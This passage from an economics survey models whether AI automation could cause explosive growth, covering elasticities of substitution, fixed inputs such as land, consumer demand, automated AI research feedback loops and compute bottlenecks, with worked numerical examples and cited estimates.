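The expression after K takes the place of A, so σ matters again. Suppose σ is 0.5 and productivity becomes infinite in half of the tasks but stays at 1 in the other half. Output per unit of capital then rises from 1 to only 4. At σ = 0.2 it would rise to only 2.4. Growth can no longer accelerate without limit, but it continues because investors can still build more power plants of the same quality. With the saving and depreciation rates used before, the rise from 1 to 4 increases growth from 16 to 79 per cent a year. Slow progress in some automated tasks is therefore an argument against a Type I or Type II explosion, but only a weak argument against fast growth.

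An input in fixed supply is a greater obstacle, because accumulation cannot increase it. The relevant σ is then between the fixed input, say land, and all other inputs. Suppose that land initially earns 5 per cent of income and that technology does not improve. If σ is 0.5, output can rise at most 20-fold, and land's share of income rises towards 100 per cent. Output can only about double if σ is 0.2, but can reach 160,000 times its starting level if σ is 0.8. Better technology can raise these limits, but if σ is below one, long-run growth can be no faster than growth in the output that a given amount of land can support.

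There is no such maximum at σ = 1, the Cobb-Douglas case that Trammell and Korinek prefer. With a land share of 5 per cent, full automation raises the multiplier on technical progress from 1.5 to 20, so long-run growth still rises more than tenfold. But as in Zeira's model, the economy would take well over a century to reach that rate.

Korinek and Suh seem to contradict this. They also combine a fixed resource with everything else in a Cobb-Douglas function, but their economy stagnates and wages fall to the return on capital, even if the tail of difficult tasks never ends. This is because they hold A constant, so there is no technical progress for the land multiplier to apply to. Even then, stagnation can be far off. In the economy with A = 1 used above, a land share of 5 per cent would stop growth only after capital had increased about three trillion-fold, and a share of 10 per cent only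 after it had increased 1.7 million-fold.

Estimates based on physical quantities are more cautious than those based on income shares. Like Trammell and Korinek, Erdil and Besiroglu see ample room for energy use to grow, but they estimate that built-up land already covers 1.5 million of the 100 million habitable square kilometres. If output needed land in fixed proportion, it could grow 67-fold before running out of habitable land, which would take 16 years at 30 per cent a year.

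## Whether consumer demand for slow-growing goods holds growth back

Even if machines can make everything, growth may depend on what people want to buy. Once people have plenty of the goods that machines supply quickly, they may spend most of their money on goods whose supply grows slowly. In this section, σ means the elasticity of substitution between consumer goods unless otherwise stated.

The argument depends on how statisticians measure growth. As in the earlier two-good example, they weight each good's growth rate by its current share of spending, and σ determines whether the weights shift toward fast-growing or slow-growing goods.

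### Industries with different productivity growth

Ngai and Pissarides (2004), in *Structural Change in a Multi-Sector Model of Growth*, work this out for an economy with many consumer goods. Every industry combines capital and labour in the same way, and industries differ only in how fast their productivity grows. One of them, manufacturing, also makes the capital goods. If consumers have a CES utility function, spending on good i relative to good j grows at the rate

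(1 − σ) × (productivity growth in j − productivity growth in i)

Workers move to the industries that gain a larger share of consumer spending. When σ is below one, these are the industries with slower productivity growth, and eventually almost everyone either makes capital goods or works in the consumer industry where productivity grows slowest. An industry in between may first gain workers from industries with faster productivity growth and later lose them to industries with slower growth. When σ is above one, workers move towards the industry where productivity grows fastest, and when σ is exactly one, they stay where they are.

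These shifts have been slow because gaps in productivity growth have been small. With σ at 0.5 and a gap of 2 percentage points, relative spending on the slower-growing good takes 70 years to double. If AI widened the gap to 30 points, relative spending would double in less than five years.

The result also depends on how finely one divides consumption. Ngai and Pissarides expect a low elasticity between broad groups of goods but accept that it may exceed one within a group, as with typewriters and word processors. Spending can then shift to the faster-improving goods within each group, even as it shifts overall to the groups that improve slowly.

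In their model, total output can grow at a constant rate throughout, whereas Baumol expected growth to fade to zero. They attribute the difference to capital, which Baumol left out. But they measure output in units of manufactured goods. In a spending-weighted index, their equations imply that consumption per person grows at

αg + average productivity growth in the consumer industries

where α is capital's exponent in production and g is the growth rate of capital per worker. The average falls towards the slowest industry's rate as spending shifts. The term αg does not fall, because extra machines raise output in slow industries too.

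Suppose manufacturing productivity grows by 2 per cent a year and productivity in the slowest industry does not grow. With α at one third, capital per worker grows by 3 per cent a year and consumption grows by at least 1 per cent. With α at 0.9, capital per worker grows by 20 per cent and consumption by at least 18 per cent. Slow industries therefore hold growth back less as machines do more of the work, provided machines also help to produce the slow goods.

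### New goods that start scarce

Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, argues that measured growth could stay slow even after full automation. If automation also brings new goods, and their supply grows slowly, spending on them can pull average growth down. This differs from the usual objection about bottlenecks, which concerns existing goods that only people can make.

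He gives two reasons why new goods might grow slowly. Researchers have to divide their efforts among more goods, so each good improves more slowly. And where producers learn by doing, they get little practice making a good that is still expensive and rare.

His formula for consumers' utility limits how much satisfaction anyone can get from a single good. In a simple version, c units of a good give satisfaction of c/(1 + c), which never exceeds one. Suppose a fully automated economy makes only one good at first. Using all its resources, it could make 10 units of that good, and this maximum grows by 30 per cent a year. Automation also makes a new good possible, but it is initially just too expensive for anyone to buy. The maximum output of the new good grows by only 1 per cent a year.

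The table shows what happens, with growth compounding continuously. Measured growth is the average of 30 per cent and 1 per cent, weighted by spending. (Only the order of the satisfaction figures matters, because utility has no natural unit.)

| Years elapsed | Share of spending on the old good | Measured growth | Satisfaction with both goods | Satisfaction with the old good only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
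| 0 | 100% | 30% | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 24% | 8.1% | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 5% | 2.6% | 1.08 | 1.00 |
| 30 | 1% | 1.3% | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.12 | 1.00 |

If growth was 2 per cent before automation, it is below that rate after 23 years. Without the new good, measured growth would have stayed at 30 per cent for ever, but people would have been worse off.

A sceptic can reply that the slowdown comes from the assumed utility function, not from automation. When people have plenty of both goods, this function behaves like a CES function with σ = 0.5, so the example is close to the case that Ngai and Pissarides analyse. Even without automation, growth would eventually have fallen to 1 per cent if the old good's maximum had kept growing at 2 per cent and the new good had been available. And if automation had raised both goods' growth rates fifteenfold, overall growth would have settled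 at 15 per cent.

The reply describes the mechanism correctly, but it doesn't show that growth must speed up. That depends on whether automation speeds up production of the goods people will be buying by then. Trammell points out that automated research could change which goods are invented as well as how quickly.

A stronger objection is that the number of machines also grows. If the same machines can make every good and their number grows by 16 per cent a year, measured consumption grows by 16 per cent plus the weighted average improvement in what each machine can do. Shifting spending to new goods can reduce the contribution from that improvement, but it doesn't affect the 16 per cent. Measured growth can therefore stay slow only if the new goods need something whose supply grows slowly, such as land, human labour or specialised machines that are hard to copy. Trammell himself accepts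 that spending could shift towards goods made by machines that replicate either more slowly or faster.

In another of Trammell's models, growth is steady even though the output of every good explodes. Goods become free one after another, as digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* already have. By the time a good becomes free, its share of spending has fallen to zero and people have moved on to goods that are still scarce. People always split their spending the same way between goods that are about to become free and goods that will take longer, so the average growth rate stays constant. Trammell tentatively suggests that something similar helps to explain the steady growth of the richest countries so far. Horii (2024), in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, also derives steady measured growth from a constant flow of new goods, without requiring the quantity, quality or variety of goods to grow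 exponentially.

### Measured growth and living standards

In the table, people are better off in the economy with slower growth. Trammell shows that if everyone has the same preferences and buys goods in the same proportions however rich they are, real consumption rises exactly when people become better off. The table's result is therefore impossible under those two conditions, but neither holds in practice.

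Without these conditions, real consumption also depends on the order of events. If people gain a new good, spend years buying it and then lose it, their measured consumption can end up lower than if the good had never existed, even though they consume the same goods in both cases.

Trammell illustrates the problem with a list of possible inventions. The supply of the first good grows by 5 per cent a year, the second by 5/2 per cent, the third by 5/3 per cent, and so on. A society that invents the first n of these goods ends up growing at 5/n per cent a year. Having four goods is better than having one, but it lowers long-run growth from 5 per cent to 1.25 per cent. Even in this world, countries with higher GDP would be better off than their neighbours at any given date. The correlation between GDP and living standards is therefore poor evidence about which of two technological futures would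 be better.

Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, try to measure living standards without real GDP. They start from the value of a statistical life, which is calculated from what people will pay to reduce a small risk of death. It equals the satisfaction people expect from the rest of their lives divided by the satisfaction from one more dollar of spending. Interest rates show how quickly the value of an extra dollar is falling, which gives

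growth of lifetime utility = growth of the value of a statistical life + rate of time preference − interest rate

For the United States from 1940 to 2024, the three figures are 6.0, 1 and 4.7 per cent a year, so lifetime utility grows by 2.3 per cent a year, or about sevenfold over the period. Another way of estimating the value of a statistical life gives a fivefold rise, while conventional calculations from consumption give roughly a doubling. The method covers new goods, but small errors compound over 84 years. Trammell and Jones calculate that if the right interest rate were 4 percentage points above the Treasury bill rate, lifetime utility would have fallen by more than half.

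Measured growth could therefore be slow after full automation even if automation had changed a lot. Slow growth would still matter for debates about explosive growth, because most models and forecasts in those debates are about GDP.

### Services that people want from people

Some services may stay scarce because customers want a human being to provide them. Trammell and Korinek cite Korinek's 2026 conjecture that demand for people could survive full automation in childcare, sport, the arts, religious services and the oversight of AI. They compare such services to horses and sailing boats, on which total spending has not approached zero even though engines took over most of their work. They add that economic theory cannot predict what human services would be worth relative to other things.

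Suppose that these services start at 10 per cent of spending and that their quantity is fixed, while machine-made goods grow by 16 per cent a year. Measured growth starts at 14.4 per cent. If σ between the two is 0.5, growth falls to 2.3 per cent after 25 years, and total consumption can never exceed ten times its starting level. If σ is one, growth stays at 14.4 per cent and people keep earning a tenth of consumer spending. If σ is 2, growth rises towards 16 per cent and the share of spending on human services falls towards zero.

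Restrepo doubts that services of this kind would limit growth. He distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. Bottleneck work must either expand without limit or become infinitely valuable if output is to grow without limit. His examples include producing energy, maintaining infrastructure and advancing science. Supplementary work can stay fixed while the economy grows, without its value rising above some ceiling. He suggests that hospitality, crafts, customer support and perhaps even academic economics are supplementary. People may keep some of this work even after machines have taken over all the bottleneck work, because replacing them would use too much computing power, but this doesn't slow growth.

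This distinction differs from the one between complements and substitutes. In a CES function with any finite σ, the value of work in fixed supply rises without limit as output grows. Every task in such a function is therefore a bottleneck by Restrepo's definition, even if σ is 2 and output could grow without that task. Work is supplementary only if what people would pay for a little more of it stays below some limit, however rich they become.

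His conclusion also requires that computers can replace the human touch at some finite cost. He asks whether parents would really keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it was not human. The example is persuasive for medicine, where patients mainly want to get well, but less so for sport. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, object that sports fans pay partly for human struggle and achievement, so no amount of computing can replace them. They add that growth could continue without limit if the value of such work had a ceiling.

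They also question whether doubling all inputs would double consumers' satisfaction, and not just output, as Restrepo's model requires. People who grow richer shift their spending towards services such as health care, but they may also have enough of some goods and want others mainly for status. Some may even want to do the work themselves, to be creative or to learn, and machines cannot satisfy that wish by doing the work for them. These objections weaken the claim that demand could never hold growth back, but they don't show how strongly it would.

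Trammell gives about a one in three chance that a good in fixed supply will permanently limit GDP growth before growth has risen tenfold. His candidates include the human touch, natural beaches, historical artefacts and uncrowded transport routes. If everything is automated, his central case is growth at about a million to ten million times today's rate, with enormous uncertainty. Overall, he thinks growth is about as likely as not to peak at no more than ten times its current rate. These are personal judgements, and he describes himself as better at generating insights than at weighing them.

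### Machines that build machines while people serve consumers

Trammell and Korinek write their example of fast growth with a constant labour share, mentioned earlier as a special feature of σ = 1, as

change in K = sAK − δK

C = ((1 − s)K)^α L^(1−α)

Here C is consumption and s is the share of machines used to build more machines. The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in the consumer industries is one. But the second equation could equally describe households that spend a fraction α of their budget on machine-made goods and the rest on services from people, with σ = 1 between the two.

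The number of machines grows at sA − δ, and consumption and wages grow α times as fast. If machines also become better at building machines, growth keeps accelerating, even though labour's share stays constant. Trammell and Korinek think the model partly resembles recent decades, in which manufacturing has become more capital-intensive while consumer services have still needed many workers.

GDP grows faster than consumption here because it also includes the new machines. With the earlier figures, α is one third, the number of machines grows by 15 per cent a year and consumption grows by 5 per cent. If half the machines build machines, investment is a quarter of GDP, so GDP grows by 7.5 per cent a year. Labour earns two thirds of the value of consumer goods and half of GDP, and both shares stay constant.

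Although the result needs an elasticity of exactly one, small departures from one take decades to have much effect. If the elasticity between capital and labour in the consumer industries is 0.9 and the rest of the example is unchanged, consumption still grows by 2.7 per cent a year after 50 years, and labour's share of income in those industries has risen from 67 to 82 per cent. With an elasticity of 1.1, consumption growth has risen to 7.5 per cent a year by then, and labour's share has fallen to 50 per cent. With an elasticity of 0.5, growth has almost stopped by then, and consumption has risen by only about 50 per cent in total.

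## Whether automated research gets round the limit

When the elasticity of substitution between production tasks, σ, is below one, the tasks left to people limit output, but that limit rises with the level of technology, A. So if machines did the research that raises A, output might explode even though people still did some production tasks. But research also consists of tasks, and people may have to do some of those too. From here on, σ means the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, until computing power is introduced as a separate input.

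### The task model applied to research

Aghion and colleagues isolate the effect of research by assuming that only labour and ideas produce goods, so that Y = AL. Capital works only in research, where the tasks combine in the same CES function as before:

change in A = A^φ [∫ X_i^ρ di]^(1/ρ)

If machines do a share b of the research tasks and S researchers do the rest, this becomes

change in A = A^φ F(BK, CS)

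B and C depend on b and σ as they do in the goods model. Effective research, F(BK, CS), replaces R^λ in the earlier idea production function, with λ equal to one.

Suppose σ is below one and machines permanently take over a fixed set of research tasks. Capital per researcher grows with the economy, so researchers eventually become the scarce input, and effective research approaches a constant times CS. If φ is below one, long-run growth in technology is then n/(1 − φ), where n is the growth rate of the number of researchers. This rate does not depend on b, so automation permanently raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate.

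For example, suppose σ is 0.5, 1 − φ is 3, n is 1 per cent a year and capital is already plentiful. If machines' share of research tasks rises from a half to three quarters, C quadruples. Growth in technology jumps from 0.33 to 1.33 per cent a year, but falls back to 0.6 per cent after 50 years. By then technology is 30 per cent above its old path, and the gap never exceeds 59 per cent. The same step would raise growth permanently only if φ were exactly one.

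Continuous automation has a larger effect. If machines take over a constant fraction θ of the remaining research tasks each year, C grows at θ/(1 − σ), and long-run growth in technology becomes

(θ/(1 − σ) + n)/(1 − φ)

Automation lets even a fixed number of researchers sustain exponential growth, because they concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. With θ at 1 per cent and the other figures unchanged, the formula gives growth of 1 per cent a year, three times the rate without automation.

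However, the formula holds only if capital grows faster than effective researchers. Aghion and colleagues note that this condition is met for many parameter values, for example when φ is positive. It is not met here, where φ is −2, because effective researchers would grow by 3 per cent a year and capital, which grows with output, by only 2 per cent. Machines then become the scarce input in research, and long-run growth is n/(−φ), or 0.5 per cent. With these figures, raising the automation rate above 0.25 per cent of the remaining tasks a year adds nothing further to long-run growth.

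When σ is above one, researchers are no longer essential, and effective research eventually grows as fast as capital. Aghion and colleagues conclude that growth then explodes under fairly general conditions, even without further automation, which is one reason they give for focusing on σ below one. But an explosion still requires φ to be positive. If φ is −2, growth settles at 0.5 per cent, so steady past growth does not rule out an elasticity above one.

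The table compares the cases, assuming that the numbers of workers and researchers both grow by 1 per cent a year and that capital stays proportional to output along any steady path.

| Research tasks | Long-run growth in technology, φ = −2 | Long-run growth in technology, φ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| σ below 1, fixed share automated | 0.33% | 2% |
| σ = 0.5, 1% of remaining tasks automated each year | 0.5% | 6% |
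| σ = 1, a quarter automated | 0.36% | 4% |
| σ above 1, fixed share automated | 0.5% | Type II explosion |
| All automated, any σ | 0.5% | Type II explosion |

σ makes little difference in the first column, which is close to the estimate by Bloom and colleagues for the American economy. In the second column, σ determines whether growth is steady or explosive.

### Complete automation and the Type II explosion

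When machines do all the research, the idea production function is simply

change in A = K A^φ

If capital grows in proportion to technology, we can replace K with A and leave out the constants:

change in A = A^(1+φ)

The growth rate of technology is now A^φ, which rises with A if φ is positive. Dividing both sides by A^(1+φ) and integrating from an initial level A₀ gives

A^(−φ) = A₀^(−φ) − φt

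The right side falls steadily and reaches zero at t* = 1/(φA₀^φ), when A becomes infinite. Since A₀^φ is the initial growth rate, the date depends only on that rate and φ. If growth starts at 2 per cent a year, A becomes infinite after 50 years if φ is 1, 100 years if it is 0.5, and 500 years if it is 0.1. If φ is zero, growth stays at 2 per cent. If φ is −2, growth falls to 1 per cent after 25 years and keeps falling.

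Capital lags behind technology as growth accelerates. As in the Cobb-Douglas case, Aghion and colleagues allow for this by multiplying the two growth rates. The capital stock cancels, leaving a product proportional to A^φ. Because technology grows faster than capital, its growth rate must exceed the square root of that product, which is a constant times A^(φ/2). The exponent has halved but is still positive, so the explosion still happens at a finite date. In the example with φ at 0.5, the explosion takes about 177 years instead of 100, if capital also starts by growing at 2 per cent and does not wear out.

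Automation might also change φ. Aghion and colleagues distinguish two reasons why discoveries get harder. One is that people have to learn ever more before they can add anything new, which may matter less for an AI system that can absorb far more of what is known. The other is that the easy discoveries have already been made. They compare this to fishing, where AI may help the fishermen but "would not change what is in the pond".

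Trammell and Korinek add that large AI systems may be able to consider combinations of ideas too large for a human brain, which could raise φ. The exponent λ might rise too, because a larger budget could pay for bigger, better connected systems instead of more separate brains. These are reasons to doubt that estimates from human research apply to AI, but they don't show that φ would become positive.

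### If production still needs people

Trammell and Korinek calculate the effect of automating research alone. They keep Y proportional to AL but let capital do the research. Long-run growth in technology then rises from λn/(1 − φ) to λn/(1 − φ − λ), where n is population growth. They use Bloom and colleagues' estimate that λ/(1 − φ) is about one third. With the population growing by 1 per cent a year, technology would then grow by about 0.5 per cent a year instead of 0.33.

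A 1 per cent improvement in technology raises output, and eventually the capital available for research, by 1 per cent. The gain is small because this extra research makes up for only a third of the added difficulty of discovery. If the ratio were three fifths, the higher estimate by Ekerdt and Wu, growth would rise from 0.6 to 1.5 times population growth. With a constant population, growth would gradually fall to zero at either ratio.

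Growth could still accelerate sharply during the transition. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software matched the brain's efficiency, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. That capacity has been doubling about every ten months, and information-processing equipment still accounts for less than 2 per cent of US GDP. Research effort could therefore grow enormously before the need for workers to build chips limited it. At a ratio of one third, a thousandfold increase in research effort would eventually raise technology tenfold. Trammell and Korinek suggest that such a burst could hasten the arrival of machines that automate production as well, which would make the acceleration permanent.

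Some growth theorists think research faces limits that extra researchers cannot remove. Experiments may have to be done one after another, so growth approaches a maximum no matter how many researchers there are. Automating research would then only bring growth to that maximum sooner, unless better technology also raised the maximum.

Incentives may be another limit. An inventor profits only until a better invention arrives, so faster progress leaves less time to recover the cost of inventing. In an appendix, Aghion and colleagues model inventions that need a machine step followed by a human step. As the machines get faster, the reward for the human step shrinks, and growth can fall. This objection is strongest when rival firms replace one another's products, and weaker when a firm uses its own discoveries to make further ones, as AI developers do.

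### Research fields that help one another

An average for the whole economy hides large differences between fields. Trammell and Korinek put λ/(1 − φ) at about 5 for semiconductors, because their efficiency has grown five times as fast as their research workforce. This estimate assumes that discoveries in other industries have not contributed. They also infer a ratio above one for AI software. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. In a field where the ratio is above one, fully automated research could accelerate even with a fixed number of people and chips, if better software increased the number of AI researchers in proportion and nothing else became scarce.

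Davidson, Halperin and colleagues extend the Cobb-Douglas condition to several research sectors and show how to combine fields with different returns. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the condition in a general form. It uses a matrix in which each entry is the percentage by which a 1 per cent advance in one field raises the flow of discoveries in another, with each field's effect on itself along the diagonal. Progress can accelerate without outside help if the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the feedback, is above one.

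Suppose that a 1 per cent advance in software raises the flow of software discoveries by 0.6 per cent and that of hardware discoveries by 0.5 per cent, and that a 1 per cent advance in hardware raises hardware discoveries by 0.6 per cent and software discoveries by 0.5 per cent. Neither field could accelerate alone, because its effect on itself is below one. The two can accelerate together because the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these effects is 1.1. If hardware helped software but software had no effect on hardware, the eigenvalue would fall to 0.6, because spillovers help to produce an explosion only if they form a loop.

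The same method can include money and data as well as discoveries. Better AI earns revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which improve AI further. With these loops included, AI progress can accelerate even if software research alone would fall short of the threshold.

Acceleration in one part of research need not last, though. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two algorithms that an AI system must run one after the other, so that their computing costs add up. The system's efficiency A then depends on the efficiencies of the two algorithms through

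1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Apart from a constant, this is a CES function with σ = 0.5. If the algorithms start with equal costs and AI improves only the second, even an infinite improvement can only double A. Progress speeds up for a while and then stalls until AI can improve the first algorithm too.

Similarly, better AI does not necessarily lead to a much bigger economy. In another example from Aghion and colleagues, AI improves itself until its ability at cognitive tasks becomes infinite. If physical tasks are also essential, the direct effect on output may be modest. Output explodes only if the AI can also make physical tasks ever more productive.

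### Explosion with some research tasks left to people

Aghion and colleagues assume that machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining research tasks each year. But if better AI speeds up research, it may also speed up automation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) therefore links automation to the level of AI technology instead of to time. The share of research tasks left to people falls by a constant percentage each time technology improves by 1 per cent. Progress can then explode with a fixed number of researchers and a fixed stock of chips, even though people always keep some tasks and σ is below one.

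Two conditions must hold, for capability and for efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. With λ and φ as before, the conditions are

λ × (percentage rise in efficiency when A rises by 1 per cent) > 1 − φ

λ × (percentage fall in the share of tasks left to people when A rises by 1 per cent) > (1 − σ)(1 − φ)

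Improving efficiency alone runs into the Baumol effect, because the tasks left to people limit total output. Improving capability alone spreads the same computing power over more tasks. A lower σ makes only the second condition harder to meet.

Each doubling of cumulative research has to at least double both efficiency and the most that research could achieve with unlimited computing power. Tadepalli's baseline estimates, based on recent data, are that it raises the first 2.1-fold and the second 11-fold. To measure capability, Tadepalli uses the "time horizon" calculated by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. This is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which an AI system succeeds in half its attempts. Tadepalli combines the growth of the time horizon with the distribution of lengths among METR's test tasks.

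The baseline σ of 0.61 comes from an earlier model by Epoch AI, but σ hardly affects the result. Even if research tasks had to be combined in fixed proportions, each doubling of research would raise the maximum set by the human tasks by a factor of about 2.5, which is enough. In simulations that vary all the inputs, both conditions hold in 49 per cent of cases, though Tadepalli does not treat this figure as a probability. Knowing σ would remove only 2 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing the speed of efficiency improvements would remove 45 per cent.

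This is a strong challenge to the view that an elasticity below one protects against an explosion. Its weak point is the measure of capability, which depends on AI automating research tasks in order of length and on the trend in METR's tests continuing for much longer tasks. If AI finds it hard to judge which questions are worth asking, however long the task, the human share could stop shrinking. Benjamin Jones (2025), whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, makes the related point that extra computing power for AI researchers becomes less valuable as it outgrows the supply of human researchers. If machines did half of the research tasks infinitely fast and people did the other half, research would speed up only twofold at σ = 0, fourfold at σ = 0.5 and 32-fold at σ = 0.8.

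### Computing power and researchers

AI research also needs computing power to run experiments, which Tadepalli's model leaves out. From here on, σ means the elasticity of substitution between that computing power and the work of researchers, whether human or AI. Even if AI can do everything a human researcher does, σ could be low, because testing ideas would still require computing power.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) models an AI developer that has a fixed stock of chips and whose AI can perfectly replace human researchers. As algorithms improve, the same chips can run more AI researchers. In the table of conditions for an explosion, A is the quality of algorithms, and γ is the exponent on computing power in the Cobb-Douglas case.

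| σ between computing power and researchers | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| below 1 | φ > 1 |
| 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 |
| above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |

When σ is below one, computing power limits effective research no matter how many AI researchers there are. An explosion then requires φ above one, and in that case a fixed team of humans could also have produced an explosion. When σ is above one, an explosion only requires λ/(1 − φ) to exceed one, so the estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for AI research would be enough. When σ is exactly one, the ratio would have to exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 3 if researchers account for a third of research costs.

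These conditions concern the long run, so an elasticity below one could still allow a large temporary acceleration. If half of research spending initially goes on computing power, unlimited researchers would add nothing to effective research at σ = 0, double it at σ = 0.5 and raise it 16-fold at σ = 0.8.

Whitfill and Wu estimate σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. A developer that minimises its costs uses more computing power per researcher when wages rise relative to the price of computing. The percentage increase for each 1 per cent rise in this relative wage is σ, so they estimate it by regressing computing power per researcher on the relative wage.

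The result depends on what counts as an input. In the first specification, the input is computing power itself, which has become much cheaper relative to researchers. Developers have increased their use of it by more than enough to offset the fall in price, which implies σ = 2.58. In the second, the input is the number of experiments that developers could run at the size of their largest models. Those models have grown so quickly that the cost of such an experiment has risen faster than wages. This specification gives an estimate for σ of −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

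| Sample or method | σ with computing power as the input | σ with frontier-size experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe their checks as qualitatively similar to the main results, but the estimate of 0.89 falls on the other side of one. Its standard error of 0.10 also makes it hard to distinguish from one. The estimate for 2020 onwards does not rule out a value below one. The first specification therefore provides only weak evidence that computing power and researchers are substitutes.

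The second specification has a more basic problem. For lack of better data, Whitfill and Wu assume that every developer always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. A wrong but constant fraction would not matter, since it would change only the constant in the regression. But the assumption also keeps the number of frontier-size experiments constant, so the estimate of how developers substitute between experiments and researchers depends on changes in headcount alone. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

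The data are not enough to determine which input is right. If researchers can learn enough from small experiments, they don't need more computing power for each experiment as models grow. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small experiments and may get better at it, but that these may reveal little about what works in much larger models. If AI researchers got better at extrapolating, they could run more useful experiments on the same chips, and computing power would limit progress less even at a low σ.

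More than a year after Whitfill and Wu's paper, Cunningham and colleagues still list it as the existing evidence on this elasticity and call its findings inconclusive. They suggest that AI companies could measure the elasticity by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. A cheaper alternative is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or twice both.

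Doubling one input may be too small a change to reveal much about σ. If researchers and computing power each account for half of costs, doubling the researchers raises effective research by 33 per cent at σ = 0.5 and by 46 per cent at σ = 2. Few managers could judge their own progress precisely enough to distinguish the two. Ten times as many researchers would multiply effective research by 1.8 at σ = 0.5 and by 4.3 at σ = 2, a difference managers would be much more likely to notice.

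### Signs of acceleration and of bottlenecks

AI has rapidly taken over more of the work in AI research. Chan and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, where the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 report by Favaro and Clark that lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

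σ cannot be inferred from such figures, because they measure work done rather than discoveries. Faster progress would also be hard to interpret, because the inputs to research have been growing quickly too. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's report in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Faster progress would be evidence against a σ of zero if AI researchers multiplied while experiments stayed constant, but if both grew together, progress could accelerate at any σ. To tell these cases apart, one would need to know how much computing power went to experiments, training and AI researchers over the same period.

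AI also helps much more with some kinds of research than with others. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally outperform people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but solve few complex debugging problems. As AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck may move to others, such as testing, and researchers may build up backlogs of untested hypotheses.

If hypotheses and tests were complements, one would expect growing backlogs of untested hypotheses, but the backlogs would not show how strongly the two complement each other. A longer list of hypotheses can still be useful if it lets scientists choose better ones to test. Estimating σ between the two stages would require knowing how many more discoveries scientists make when they have more hypotheses but no more tests.

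Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the feedback in AI research directly. They estimate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's measure of AI ability, made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Using engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the actual gain per point has been about 9 per cent since coding agents arrived, though it is probably rising.

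They also describe a way to calculate the gain from spending, which is to multiply the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers by a factor they put between 0.15 and 0.3. A gain of 15 per cent would therefore require AI researchers to take at least half of research spending, and even the 9 per cent would require at least 30 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues think the share is still low, so the engineers' reports may overstate the gain. How the share changes as AI researchers become more plentiful depends on σ between them and the other research inputs. If σ is below one, the share will eventually fall and the feedback will weaken, whereas if σ is above one, the share and the feedback will both grow.

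## What the measured elasticities are

Economists have published thousands of estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, far fewer for consumer goods, and almost none for tasks. Models of automation mostly need the elasticity between tasks, so modellers infer it from the one between capital and labour. Here σ means the elasticity between capital and labour unless otherwise stated.

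### Why σ is hard to measure

When wages rise relative to the cost of capital, firms use more capital per worker, and σ measures how strongly they respond. The obvious method is to compare the growth of the two ratios. But technology also changes how much capital firms want. If B is the productivity of capital and C the productivity of labour, as in the task model, a CES function implies

growth of K/L = σ × growth of w/r + (1 − σ) × growth of C/B

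where w is the wage and r is the yearly cost of using a unit of capital. Economists can observe K/L and w/r. They cannot observe C/B, whose growth they call the bias of technical change.

Suppose capital per worker grows by 2.5 per cent a year and wages grow by 2 per cent a year relative to the cost of capital. If technology improves capital and labour equally, σ must be 1.25, so the two are gross substitutes. But if technology improves labour 3 percentage points a year faster than capital, the same data imply a σ of 0.5, which would make them gross complements. More years of the same data would not show which assumption is right.

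Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez proved in 1978 that data over time on output, inputs and marginal products cannot identify σ by themselves, as Oberfield and Raval (2021) explain in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*. Economists have to assume something about the bias of technical change or find changes in wages or capital costs that are unrelated to it. The assumption affects the estimates. Berndt (1976) assumed no bias and found a σ of one for the United States, while Antràs (2004) and Klump, McAdam and Willman (2007) allowed for bias and found values from 0.5 to 0.9.

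### Estimates for capital and labour

The best-known estimate above one is 1.25, which Karabarbounis and Neiman (2014) obtained by comparing changes in the price of capital across countries. They proposed that labour's share of income had fallen around the world because cheaper investment goods had led firms to replace workers. This explanation works only if σ is above one. If the cost of capital falls by a quarter relative to wages, a capital share of 35 per cent rises to 37 per cent when σ is 1.25, but falls to 32 per cent when σ is 0.6.

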